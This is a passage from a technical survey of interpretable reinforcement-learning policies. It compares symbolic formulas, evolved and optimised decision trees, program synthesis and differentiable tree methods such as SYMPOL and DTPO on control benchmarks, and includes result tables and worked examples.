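In one version of the experiment, the formulas could also use a simulator's prediction of the next state and reward. The table shows the results of that version for formulas of up to six symbols. The planner uses the simulator to look ten steps ahead. Fitted Q-iteration is the older learning method that Bastani and colleagues also tried on cart-pole.

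| Task | State variables | Actions | Distinct candidates | Best formula's return | Planner's return | Fitted Q-iteration's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1 | 2 | 31,198 | 64.32 | 60.45 | 64.3 |
| Car on the hill | 2 | 2 | 136,026 | 0.282 | −0.116 | 0.29 |
| Acrobot | 4 | 2 | 548,238 | 0.0157 | 0.0001 | 0.0447 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 9 | 1,204,809 | 0 (maximum) | – | 0 (maximum) |
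| HIV treatment | 6 | 4 | 798,004 | 3.74 × 10⁹ | 3.02 × 10⁹ | 4.16 × 10⁹ |

The formulas roughly matched fitted Q-iteration on three tasks and did worse on the acrobot (a two-link swinging robot) and HIV treatment. The comparison slightly favours the formulas, because the search for them had unlimited use of the simulator, while fitted Q-iteration learned from a fixed set of data.

Running times rose steeply with the number of symbols. On a 1.9 GHz processor, the task with y and v took about an hour with five symbols and 14 hours with six. The bicycle task took about 17 days with six symbols.

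The best formula for HIV treatment was √E′ / ln(T₁′), where E′ is the predicted concentration of the immune cells that fight the infection and T₁′ is that of the healthy cells that the virus attacks. A doctor can see the policy's goal but cannot work out a decision by hand, because that requires the simulator's predictions for all four treatments, so the simulator is in effect part of the policy. The best formula that didn't use the simulator scored 5.2 million, about 0.1% as much. Maes and colleagues explain that five symbols are too few to combine information about the patient with both treatment variables, so the policy chose one of those variables at random. Allowing a sixth symbol did not help.

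### Evolving longer formulas

Genetic programming can search among longer formulas because it tries only a tiny fraction of them. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, chooses the better ones more often as parents, and swaps parts between pairs of parents to make new candidates. For example, swapping 0.5 × ω and v between the parents θ + 0.5 × ω and 2 × x − v gives θ + v and 2 × x − 0.5 × ω.

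Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas with a depth of up to 5 when drawn as a tree of operations. Their method was intended for industrial plants, where running a bad policy could be dangerous, so it trains neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system responds and tests every candidate formula on those networks. One cart-pole run tested 1,000 formulas per generation for 1,000 generations, simulating 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, or about 10¹¹ steps in total.

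The search measures a formula's size by adding up the weights of its symbols. A variable, a constant, an addition or a multiplication counts as 1, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5. The weights let a user steer the search away from operations that are harder to read. The search returns the best formula of each size, and the user chooses among them.

In the mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A formula of size 1, just the car's velocity, always succeeded because it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Larger formulas got the car to the top sooner. For cart-pole, ten independent runs produced formulas with the same variables in nearly the same proportions, which suggests the search reliably finds this solution.

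On the learned model of cart-pole, a neural policy did slightly better than the formulas. On the true dynamics, the typical formula of size 11 or more did better than the network, which has a size of 2,471 by the same measure. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to exploit errors in the model. A short formula has less freedom to do this, so in this case restricting the search to readable policies improved performance on the true dynamics.

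The hardest task was the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with three controls, random disturbances and delayed effects. The controller needs the recent history of six signals, so its input is 30 past values of each, or 180 numbers. With 180 variables and about 20 other symbols, there are 6.4 × 10¹³ strings of just six symbols, far too many to enumerate. Each evolved policy consists of three formulas, one for each control. Policies with a total size of 11 or more did better on the true dynamics than a neural policy of size 43,617.

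Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming to copy the neural policy's actions. The copies were nearly as good as the directly searched policies on the mountain car, clearly worse on cart-pole and very poor on the Industrial Benchmark, even though the copying runs on the last two tasks had populations ten times as large. Direct search therefore beat plain copying in this experiment, but the copying used neither DAgger's extra states nor VIPER's weights, so the results don't show how direct search compares with better distillation.

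*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* replaced random variation with a neural network that writes formulas one symbol at a time.

 

Training then makes the network more likely to generate formulas that earn high returns. A robot with six motors needs six formulas, and if each has a million candidates, there are 10³⁶ combinations. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* avoids searching them jointly. It starts with a trained neural policy that controls all the motors, then searches for a formula for one motor while the neural policy controls the others. It fixes that formula before moving on to the next motor. This requires only six single-formula searches, but it also requires a trained neural policy, so for such tasks the method is partly indirect.

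### Exact tree policies

The exact solvers for classification rely on solving the two sides of a split separately. The sides aren't independent in a control task, because the best action in each leaf depends on the rest of the tree. In the cart-pole task, for example, pushing the cart left in one leaf may lead to states that belong to another leaf.

Vos and Verwer handle the whole tree at once in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They start from a standard way of solving a Markov decision process as a linear program. Its unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a), meaning how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The solver maximises

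```
sum of x(s, a) × reward(s, a) over all states and actions
```

The constraints make the frequencies consistent with the task's starting states and transition probabilities. Vos and Verwer add constraints so that the policy takes one action in each state, chosen by a decision tree of limited size with one threshold at each internal node. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose solvers can solve to proven optimality given enough time.

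This approach needs a finite list of states and exact transition probabilities. Cart-pole's four variables are continuous, so they would first have to be divided into intervals. Using 20 intervals for each variable gives 160,000 states and, with two actions, 320,000 frequencies, not counting the tree itself. A fifth variable divided the same way would multiply both numbers by 20.

*SPOT* (2025) presents a faster way to optimise tree policies. It reports finding optimal or near-optimal trees on problems where Vos and Verwer's approach failed or took too long. It also describes scalability as a key open challenge for tree policies.

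### Evolved trees

Evolution does not need a list of states, only a simulator. Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, evolved axis-aligned trees by making random changes, such as replacing a test, moving a threshold or removing a branch. The fitness of a tree is

```
average return − standard deviation of return − α × number of nodes
```

In the maize task, the policy decides each day how much nitrogen fertiliser to add to a simulated field. Each fitness score came from 100 episodes. The best trees from 50 runs per task (30 for maize) had the following results in 1,000 further episodes.

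| Task | State variables | Tree size, nodes | Tree's return | Tree's success rate | Network's return | Network's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 7 | −106.5 | 100% | −113.0 | 39% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 37 | 237.7 | 91% | 254.3 | 97% |
| Maize | 12 | 5 | 57.7 | 83% | 59.2 | 80% |

The Lunar Lander tree has 19 leaves, yet its return is similar to the 233 that Ringer and Tokic reported for a tree with up to 1,024 leaves. The studies used different teachers, but the comparison suggests that most of the larger tree's leaves were unnecessary.

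However, purely direct search succeeded only on the smaller tasks. When evolution started from random trees, it found the 5-node cart-pole tree and a perfect 9-node mountain-car tree, but it failed on Lunar Lander, where even the tree the paper highlighted landed successfully in only 6% of episodes. To get good Lunar Lander trees, Costa had to add a tree distilled from a neural network to the starting population. The resulting trees averaged a 92% success rate and 279 nodes. Pruning the distilled tree before evolution reduced the averages to 84% and 50 nodes.

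Costa attributes the failure from random starts to the size of good Lunar Lander trees and to how easily small changes break them. The fitness function may also have contributed. With α = 2, growing a tree from 7 nodes to 37 adds a 60-point penalty, which builds up step by step, perhaps long before the extra nodes improve the landing.

Returns are also too noisy for the search to tell reliably whether a single small cut is worthwhile. Removing one leaf and its test saves only 4 points of penalty, but the best tree's returns have a standard deviation of 72.5, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 7 points. Running more episodes per tree would reduce this error but make every generation slower.

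Evolution that starts from trees distilled from a mediocre teacher can produce trees that outperform the teacher. The mountain-car network met the success threshold in only 39% of episodes, but evolution from its distilled trees averaged 74%, and the best trees always succeeded.

The maize tree shows what a reader can learn from a small policy. Both of its tests check the crop's growth stage. It adds about 14 kg of nitrogen per hectare each day during one early stage and almost none at other times, without using the weather or soil data. In the simulator, its return was higher than the 55.2 achieved by a fixed schedule based on an expert's experiment. The Lunar Lander tree took much more work to interpret. Costa divided it into six subtrees and watched which leaves were active during flight to find out what each one did.

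### Adding a split only when it pays

Another way to keep a tree small is to start with a single leaf and add a split only when it is justified. Earlier methods of this kind usually split a leaf when that made the tree's estimates of future reward more accurate, which can waste nodes. If the pole is nearly upright in one state and about to fall left in another, their expected returns differ greatly, but the right action may be to push left in both, so the policy doesn't need a split to separate them.

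Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, split a leaf only when the policy's expected return would rise enough. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action and also keeps estimates for a set of possible splits. The value of a split is

```
share of steps that reach the leaf ×
    (left share × gain on the left + right share × gain on the right)
```

The gain on each side is the best Q-value there minus the Q-value of the leaf's current action. Suppose 40% of all steps reach a leaf whose current action has a Q-value of 10. A split sends 70% of these steps left, where the best action has a Q-value of 10.5, and 30% right, where the best action has a Q-value of 14. The split's value is 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.62.

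The algorithm makes the split only if this value exceeds a threshold, which shrinks slightly after every step without a split. If the threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.01% per step, it drops below 0.62 after about 4,800 steps. After a split, the threshold returns to its starting value so that the estimates in the new leaves have time to improve.

Roth and colleagues tested the method on one task, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with an earlier method by Larry Pyeatt that splits according to changes in the Q-values. Each result is an average over ten runs of 500,000 training steps.

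| Method | Tree size, nodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.7 ± 59.1 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for return | 20.2 | −18.6 ± 0.5 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 ± 26.5 |

One of the ten 7-node trees failed, and the other nine averaged −18.8, almost as good as the larger trees. When Roth and colleagues forced Pyeatt's method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its return fell to about −103. The task could be solved with fewer than 194 nodes, but Pyeatt's method could not find a good small tree.

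The algorithm needs far fewer training steps than the 10¹¹ simulated steps of genetic programming because it improves a single tree instead of testing a million separate candidates. However, it never removes or changes a split, so an early mistake stays in the tree. A high starting threshold produces smaller trees by making the algorithm wait for better estimates, but with one above 10⁸, the tree could not grow enough within the training time and the return collapsed.

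### Programs and sketches

Programs can be shorter than trees because they can use loops, memory and ready-made operations, but these options also enlarge the search. Qiu and Zhu (2022) identify the discrete, non-differentiable search space as a central difficulty in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*. For example, changing "and" to "or" in one condition can turn a good controller into a useless one, and there are no intermediate programs between the two.

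Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) made the search manageable in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* with a hand-written sketch and a neural guide. A sketch is a program with blanks. For a simulated racing car, a simplified one might look like this:

```
if [condition on the sensors]: steer with controller [settings A]
else: steer with controller [settings B]
```

The controllers follow a standard engineering design that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, so the search only has to fill in the details that the design leaves open. A previously trained neural network provides the actions to imitate, and the search repeatedly looks for a program similar to the current one that matches those actions better. As in DAgger, the comparison adds new states that the program reaches in its own episodes. The finished programs drove more smoothly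 than the network and transferred better to tracks outside the training set.

With the guide, the search doesn't have to run every candidate for a full race, but the method then depends on a good network. It also depends on the sketch, because a person had already decided that the car should switch between standard controllers. The experiment is therefore evidence that search can complete a sensible design, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have come up with one.

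*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* criticises earlier methods for relying on restricted forms, such as trees and predefined templates, or on extra supervision, such as expert demonstrations. Its method learns to represent programs as points in a continuous space, then searches that space for a program with a high return. This avoids the need for a task-specific template, but the designer still chooses the programming language.

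A language model can also write the programs from which a search starts. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a language model a description of a task for Karel, a simple robot in a grid world. The model wrote candidate programs in Python, and software converted them into Karel's small programming language. A local search then improved the programs by changing them and running the results. Because the first candidates reflected the task description, the search needed fewer program runs than earlier methods. It still had to run each candidate to score it, and the tasks were still small grid worlds.

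Karel's language includes commands such as "move" and "turn left" and tests such as "is the way ahead clear?". A Karel program runs that test with a single symbol, whereas a robot with a camera would need a large vision system. Similarly, the obstacle task that Roth and colleagues used offers an action that moves the robot straight towards the goal, so a tree with this action doesn't have to work out the direction. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* points out that a simple model built on complex, highly engineered features is not decomposable, because a reader cannot understand its inputs intuitively. Karel's test avoids this problem because it is easy to understand, but it still makes the policy look simpler than the task. A fair comparison of program lengths therefore has to use the same features and operations for every program.

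## Experiments that replace discrete search with continuous optimisation

A neural network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the result. The list of these effects, called the gradient, guides training by showing how to adjust all the weights at once. Discrete search has no gradient to guide it. A relaxation provides one for readable models by replacing their yes/no choices with quantities that vary smoothly.

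### How a soft tree works

Suppose a node in an oblique tree applies this test:

```
go right if 0.6·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ > 0.5, otherwise go left
```

For the input (0.2, 0.9), the weighted sum is 0.57, so the input goes right. Raising the threshold to 0.51 or 0.56 changes nothing, but at 0.57 the input switches to the left. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold.

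A soft tree sends the input both ways, with a probability for each:

```
p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (0.6·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.5)))
```

This S-shaped function is the sigmoid, and α sets its steepness. With α = 10, the input goes right with probability 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.51 now lowers the probability to 0.65, so the computer can calculate which way to move the threshold.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. In a tree of depth 2 with this node at the root, the calculation might look like this:

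| Path | Probability of reaching the leaf | Leaf's probability of pushing right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.297 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| left, right | 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.033 | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| right, left | 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.134 | 0.3 | 0.040 |
| right, right | 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.536 | 0.9 | 0.482 |

The tree pushes right with a total probability of 0.57. This total changes smoothly with every weight, threshold and leaf value, so they can all be adjusted together using one gradient. A policy-gradient algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

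Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of training to soft trees. They first compared policy gradients with Q-learning on a row of four states where the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning settled at five different thresholds, only one of them correct, while the policy gradient settled only at about 2.47. Although the example is tiny, it led them to recommend policy gradients for soft trees.

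A steeper sigmoid brings a soft tree closer to an ordinary one but weakens the gradient. With a steepness of α = 100, an input whose weighted sum is 0.3 above the threshold goes right with near certainty, and the slope there is almost zero. Training therefore works better with gentle sigmoids, although these make the soft tree hardest to convert into an ordinary one.

### Discretisation and information loss

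A soft tree is hard to read because the reader has to follow every path and compute a weighted sum at every node. Silva and colleagues therefore discretise the tree after training. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

In the example node, the larger weight is 0.6, so the test becomes x₁ > 0.5 / 0.6, or x₁ > 0.83. The input (0.2, 0.9) went right before and now goes left. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two tests disagree on 42% of inputs. Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold, because dropping x₂ without any other adjustment amounts to assuming that it is always 0. Testing x₁ > 0.42 instead would cut the disagreement to 21%, the lowest that a test on a single feature can achieve for this node.

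The largest weight can also belong to the wrong feature, because a weight's size depends on the feature's units. Switching from metres to centimetres makes the weight 100 times smaller without changing the test.

Following a single path causes further loss. Suppose an input reaches one leaf with probability 0.4 and three others with probability 0.2 each. If the first leaf pushes left and the others push right, the soft tree pushes right 60% of the time, but the hard tree always pushes left. *POETREE* (2022), a method that represents observed decision-making policies as trees, also takes its answer from the most probable leaf. It can penalise large weights during training, which encourages tests with fewer features, so less should be lost when the tree is simplified.

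Silva and colleagues measured returns before and after discretisation on four tasks. In the wildfire task, two drones follow two spreading fires, and the return is higher when the drones stay close to the fires. In the StarCraft II task, three units search for enemies and fight them.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
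| Soft tree, discretised | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree copied from the best model | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Discretisation barely reduced the score on cart-pole but reduced it by 186 points on Lunar Lander. The comparison with the network is less informative because this network was weak. Other researchers' networks have scored well over 200 on Lunar Lander.

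Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) reran the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* and got a much worse result on cart-pole, where discretisation reduced the return from 500 to 128. Their copied trees did far better than those in the earlier experiment, scoring 446 at depth 5. Silva and colleagues had reported their best agents from a range of tree sizes, while Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs and used a modified soft tree. Discretisation can evidently work on this task, but not reliably, and neither experiment settles whether it is better or worse than copying.

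### Straight-through gradients and SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion by training a tree that is hard from the start. Their method, SYMPOL, builds on GradTree, a method for ordinary prediction described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. GradTree adjusts all the tests in a tree together, whereas CART fixes them one at a time.

The method uses a straight-through gradient, which rounds the result of each test when making a decision (the forward pass) but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient (the backward pass). Suppose a node tests whether x is above 0.5 and receives x = 0.3. In the forward pass, the sigmoid of −0.2 is 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the input goes left. The backward pass uses the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.25. The update can therefore lower the threshold if going right would have been better, even though a small reduction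 would not change this decision.

SYMPOL chooses features in the same way. Every node stores a score and a threshold for every feature, and the forward pass uses only the feature with the highest score. If training raises the score for angular velocity above the score for angle, the node switches to testing angular velocity against that feature's own threshold.

Marton and colleagues trained each kind of policy for a million steps and tested it in 25 episodes. On Pendulum, where a motor has to swing an arm upright and hold it there, the best possible return is close to 0.

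| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, discretised | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Copied tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Copied tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

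The benefit of avoiding discretisation was clearest on Pendulum. The soft tree and SYMPOL scored about the same before discretisation, but discretising the soft tree lowered its score by more than 1,000 points, while SYMPOL's tree needed no conversion. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored higher than the other trees but almost 300 points lower than the neural network.

A small tree can score much higher than SYMPOL's did on Lunar Lander. Costa's evolved tree scored 237.7 with 37 nodes, while SYMPOL's trees averaged 55 nodes. Costa's tree was the best of many runs and was trained with help from distillation, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The result still suggests that SYMPOL's low return came from its training rather than from a limit on what small trees can do.

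Marton and colleagues measured information loss with Cohen's d, the difference between the trained model's return and the final model's return, divided by their typical spread. By convention, a value above 0.8 is a large effect. The average over the five tasks was 3.4 for copied trees of depth 5, 2.5 for copied trees of depth 8, 3.1 for discretised soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

These averages combine widely varying results. The figure for copied trees of depth 5 comes mostly from Pendulum, where d was 13.1, and on the mountain car the copy did better than its teacher. SYMPOL's near-zero average includes a value of −1.0 on the mountain car that cancels smaller positive values elsewhere. SYMPOL's trained tree is also its final tree, so its differences can only reflect the use of different episodes for validation and testing. The lack of a conversion step is better evidence than the average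 that SYMPOL loses nothing.

SYMPOL's trees started at depth 7 with 255 possible nodes, but averaged 50.5 after pruning. Pruning removes tests whose answer is already certain, such as "is x below 0.6?" after a "yes" to "is x below 0.5?". The copied trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. SYMPOL's trees are still larger than they need to be. Its cart-pole trees averaged 39.4 nodes, while Costa's perfect tree had five. One 59-node cart-pole tree has its main logic near the top, and many of its lower tests check the cart's position, which Marton and colleagues say the task doesn't require.

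Axis-aligned trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than they suit physics tasks. In a 7 × 7 grid world with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the network 0.760, and a copied tree of depth 5 scored 0.458.

### A wrong goal visible in the tree

In DistShift, another grid world, an agent must get past strips of lava to reach a goal. The goal is always in the top right corner during training, and the lava never moves. The agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, and each test in its tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square of that area.

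SYMPOL's agent solved the task consistently, with a return of 0.939. But when Marton and colleagues read its tree, they found that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. It kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava. Following the wall happened to lead to the corner where the goal was.

The tree therefore implied that the agent would fail if the goal moved. The researchers put the goal and the lava in random positions, and the agent got stuck. In one run it walked straight past the goal. They then retrained the agent with random positions. The new tree has seven tests, four of which check for the goal, and it solved the randomised task.

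Reading the tree exposed a fault that did not show in the return. Unreadable policies failed in the same way, and someone would have had to think of moving the goal to find the fault in them. However, DistShift exists to test for this kind of mistake, so the researchers had good reason to look for it. The case also supports readable policies in general more than SYMPOL in particular, since copied trees scored slightly higher on the original task.

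The wildfire tree from Silva and colleagues may contain a similar shortcut. It never sends a drone south or east, and the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. Silva and colleagues present this as a sensible reflection of the task, but the tree would probably fail on a fire that spread the other way.

### Errors in the straight-through gradient

A straight-through gradient is the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that makes the decisions. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) argue that the resulting errors can accumulate over the many updates of reinforcement learning. They write a hard oblique tree as a neural network with exact gradients.

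Each node computes its weighted sum minus its threshold, which is positive if the input should go right and negative if it should go left. Each leaf's score starts as the sum of all the nodes' absolute values, then loses the absolute value of every node on its path where the input should have gone the other way. For example, if the root's value is 0.07, the left child's is 0.2 and the right child's is −0.4, every leaf's score starts at 0.67.

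| Leaf | Subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.07 + 0.2 | 0.40 |
| left, right | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| right, left | nothing | 0.67 |
| right, right | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The leaf that the tree would choose always has the highest score, because it is the only one with nothing subtracted. The scores vary smoothly enough for ordinary gradient descent, and the finished network converts back into the tree without loss. On tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, Panda and colleagues report that these trees matched neural networks and clearly outperformed other tree methods. Their oblique tests take more work to read than single-input tests, because each one involves all the inputs.

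The method is more complicated when the output is a number, such as the force of a motor. Each leaf then contains its own linear formula, and the choice of a single leaf again gives no useful gradient. An earlier version used a straight-through gradient for that choice, but it updated the formula in only one leaf at a time. Inputs therefore tended to stay in the leaf they already used, and many leaves went unused.

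The new version blends several leaves, typically starting with four, and gradually reduces the number to one. In prediction tasks, the straight-through version had been less accurate than TAO, a leading method for improving oblique trees, on 60% of datasets. The new version was more accurate than TAO on 80% of a larger set. This is fairly direct evidence that the straight-through gradient had been reducing accuracy, although the difference mattered less in control tasks. The last step, from a blend to a single leaf, still discretises the tree. Panda and colleagues compensate by freezing the tree's tests and retraining the formulas in its leaves.

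### Refitting an ordinary tree

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use policy gradients without making the tree differentiable at all. Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out.
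2. Calculate how the action probabilities in each visited state should change. If pushing right worked well in some state, its target might rise from 0.5 to 0.6.
3. Fit a new regression tree to these targets with a greedy algorithm like CART.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the objective, and otherwise go back to the old one.

DTPO applies the gradient only to the tree's outputs, so the tests at its nodes can stay hard. The leaves still contain probabilities during training, which must be rounded to single actions. Every ten iterations, DTPO evaluates a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and at the end it returns the copy that performed best.

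Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. VIPER copied a deep Q-network, or DQN, which is a neural network that learns Q-values. The following tasks show the pattern:

| Task | DTPO | VIPER | DQN (VIPER's teacher) | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 493.8 | 367.1 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
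| Cart-pole swing-up | 413.6 | 444.0 | 599.1 | 517.1 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −628.5 | −207.5 | −153.8 | −149.3 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger against antelope | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER does well where its teacher does well. On 3D navigation, the teacher learned no useful policy for VIPER to copy. DTPO tends to succeed where the PPO network succeeds, since both use policy gradients. The results therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of learning more than the difference between direct and indirect approaches. A tree trained to copy the PPO network might have matched DTPO on the last two tasks.

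In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer varied the limit on the number of leaves and kept the best of six runs. Trees needed four leaves for near-optimal play on cart-pole, eight on a 4 × 4 frozen lake and 16 on Pendulum. Cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole starts by hanging down, required 64 to 128. The two cart-pole tasks have almost the same inputs and actions, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how large a tree must be. Vos and Verwer concede that even a swing-up tree trained with a limit of 32 leaves may be too large to interpret completely, though they could explain parts of it.

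### Relaxed formulas and logic rules

The same idea works for formulas. In *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start with a network whose units are operations such as multiplication, division, sine and logarithm, which is in effect one large formula containing many smaller ones. Each connection has a probability of being kept, and training adjusts these probabilities together with the constants. A penalty reduces the number of connections, and a straight-through gradient allows training by gradient descent even though each connection is either kept or dropped.

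Dividing by a number near zero, or taking its logarithm, produces extreme values that would ruin the gradient, so the method limits the outputs of both operations and penalises inputs in the dangerous range.

For cart-pole, the result was 17.17θ + 1.2ω, with θ and ω again the pole's angle and angular velocity. The version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions needs two formulas. If h is the lander's height and v its vertical velocity, which is negative during a fall, the formula for the main engine is

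```
thrust = (0.14 − 2.57v) × (0.48 − 0.68 × log(0.5h)) − 1.44
```

The engine fires when the result is positive. For v = −0.5, the formula gives −0.08 at a height of 1 and about 1.5 at a height of 0.2, so the lander brakes when it is falling fast near the ground. The formula for the side engines is much harder to follow because it uses five state variables and includes the cosine of a sine inside a fraction.

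| Task | Relaxed formula | Lowest and highest of seven neural methods | Earlier formula search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −151.7 | −201.6 to −145.5 | −155.4 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 283.6 | 238.5 to 276.9 | 261.4 |
| Hopper | 2,442 | 1,679 to 2,744 | 2,122 |
| Bipedal walker | 309.4 | 209.4 to 314.2 | 311.8 |

The earlier search, in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, relies on a trained neural policy. Guo and colleagues do without one, and they report using thousands of times fewer environment steps. This result is the strongest evidence that relaxation can make the search for a readable policy much more efficient without lowering the return.

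However, the relaxed formulas became long, and they are hardest to read on the tasks where they are most impressive. One of the three for the Hopper contains 20 constants and two exponentials, each with a product of two weighted sums as its exponent. A person with a calculator could work out one action but would struggle to say what the formula does.

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) uses a similar network of operations but warns that such a network may be unable to represent every policy and may explore poorly while it learns. The method therefore adds guidance from a neural network, which makes it less direct.

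Logic rules describe objects and the relations between them, as in "jump if some object is an enemy and that object is close to the player". A relaxed version gives every candidate rule a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It needs a list of candidates and has to evaluate all of them at each update.

The list of candidate rules grows quickly. With ten relations between pairs of objects and three variables to fill the two places, there are 90 possible conditions, which make 4,005 rules with two conditions and 117,480 with three. With 20 relations, the numbers rise to 16,110 and 955,860. Many of these rules are redundant or absurd, but a person or a program has to exclude them before training starts. The gradient makes it easier to choose among the candidates but doesn't shorten the list. Marton and colleagues also point out that trees can compare a feature with a threshold,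 which matters for continuous measurements, while first-order rules combine conditions that are either true or false.

### Memory and full trees

A relaxed tree has a similar problem because it must store every possible branch. SYMPOL stores two numbers for each feature at each of the 2ᵈ − 1 tests in a full tree of depth d. With the eight features of Lunar Lander, that is 2,032 numbers at depth 7 and about 17 million at depth 20. With 1,000 features, it is 254,000 at depth 7 and 2.1 billion at depth 20, which take up more than 8 gigabytes, not counting the memory the training algorithm needs.

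For balanced trees small enough for a person to read, this overhead is negligible. On four of the control tasks, SYMPOL took an average of 29 seconds to train for a million steps, and the neural network took 24.

A list of 20 if-then rules is a long, thin tree of depth 20 with only 21 leaves, and most people would find it easier to read than a full tree of depth 7. To find it, SYMPOL would have to train a tree with over a million leaves and prune almost all of them. Silva and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the rule list directly, which needs only one node per rule. However, the designer has to choose the shape in advance, and their rule lists lost more performance than their trees when discretised, falling from 500 to 414 on cart-pole and from 11.3 to 0.7 on the StarCraft II task. DTPO needs neither a full tree nor a shape chosen in advance, because a greedy algorithm determines where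 it grows branches.

### Unstable training

A small change to the root of a hard tree can send many states to different leaves and alter the policy drastically. In reinforcement learning, this also changes the data that the next update uses. To address this, Marton and colleagues collect more data as training goes on, until each update uses 128 times as many steps as at the start. They also increase the batch size, add a penalty that keeps the choice of features flexible, and estimate expected returns with a neural network that is not part of the finished policy.

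They then removed these measures one at a time and averaged the results over the five control tasks, on a scale where about 1 is the best:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 0.988 |
| Without the penalty | 0.865 |
| Without the growing amount of data | 0.598 |
| Without the growing batch size | 0.372 |
| Without a separate network for expected returns | 0.080 |

SYMPOL fits into standard algorithms, but a practitioner can't expect training to work just by replacing a neural network with a tree. On the mountain car task, removing only the growing batch size reduced the return from 94 to −1,819. The researchers also tried 60 combinations of settings for each task.

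DTPO learns a new tree in every round, so it loses anything it learned earlier that the latest batch doesn't cover. Vos and Verwer needed 10,000 steps per batch, and 50,000 could help on more complex tasks. They also report that DTPO can get stuck in local optima, which relaxation does not prevent.

### The size of the tasks

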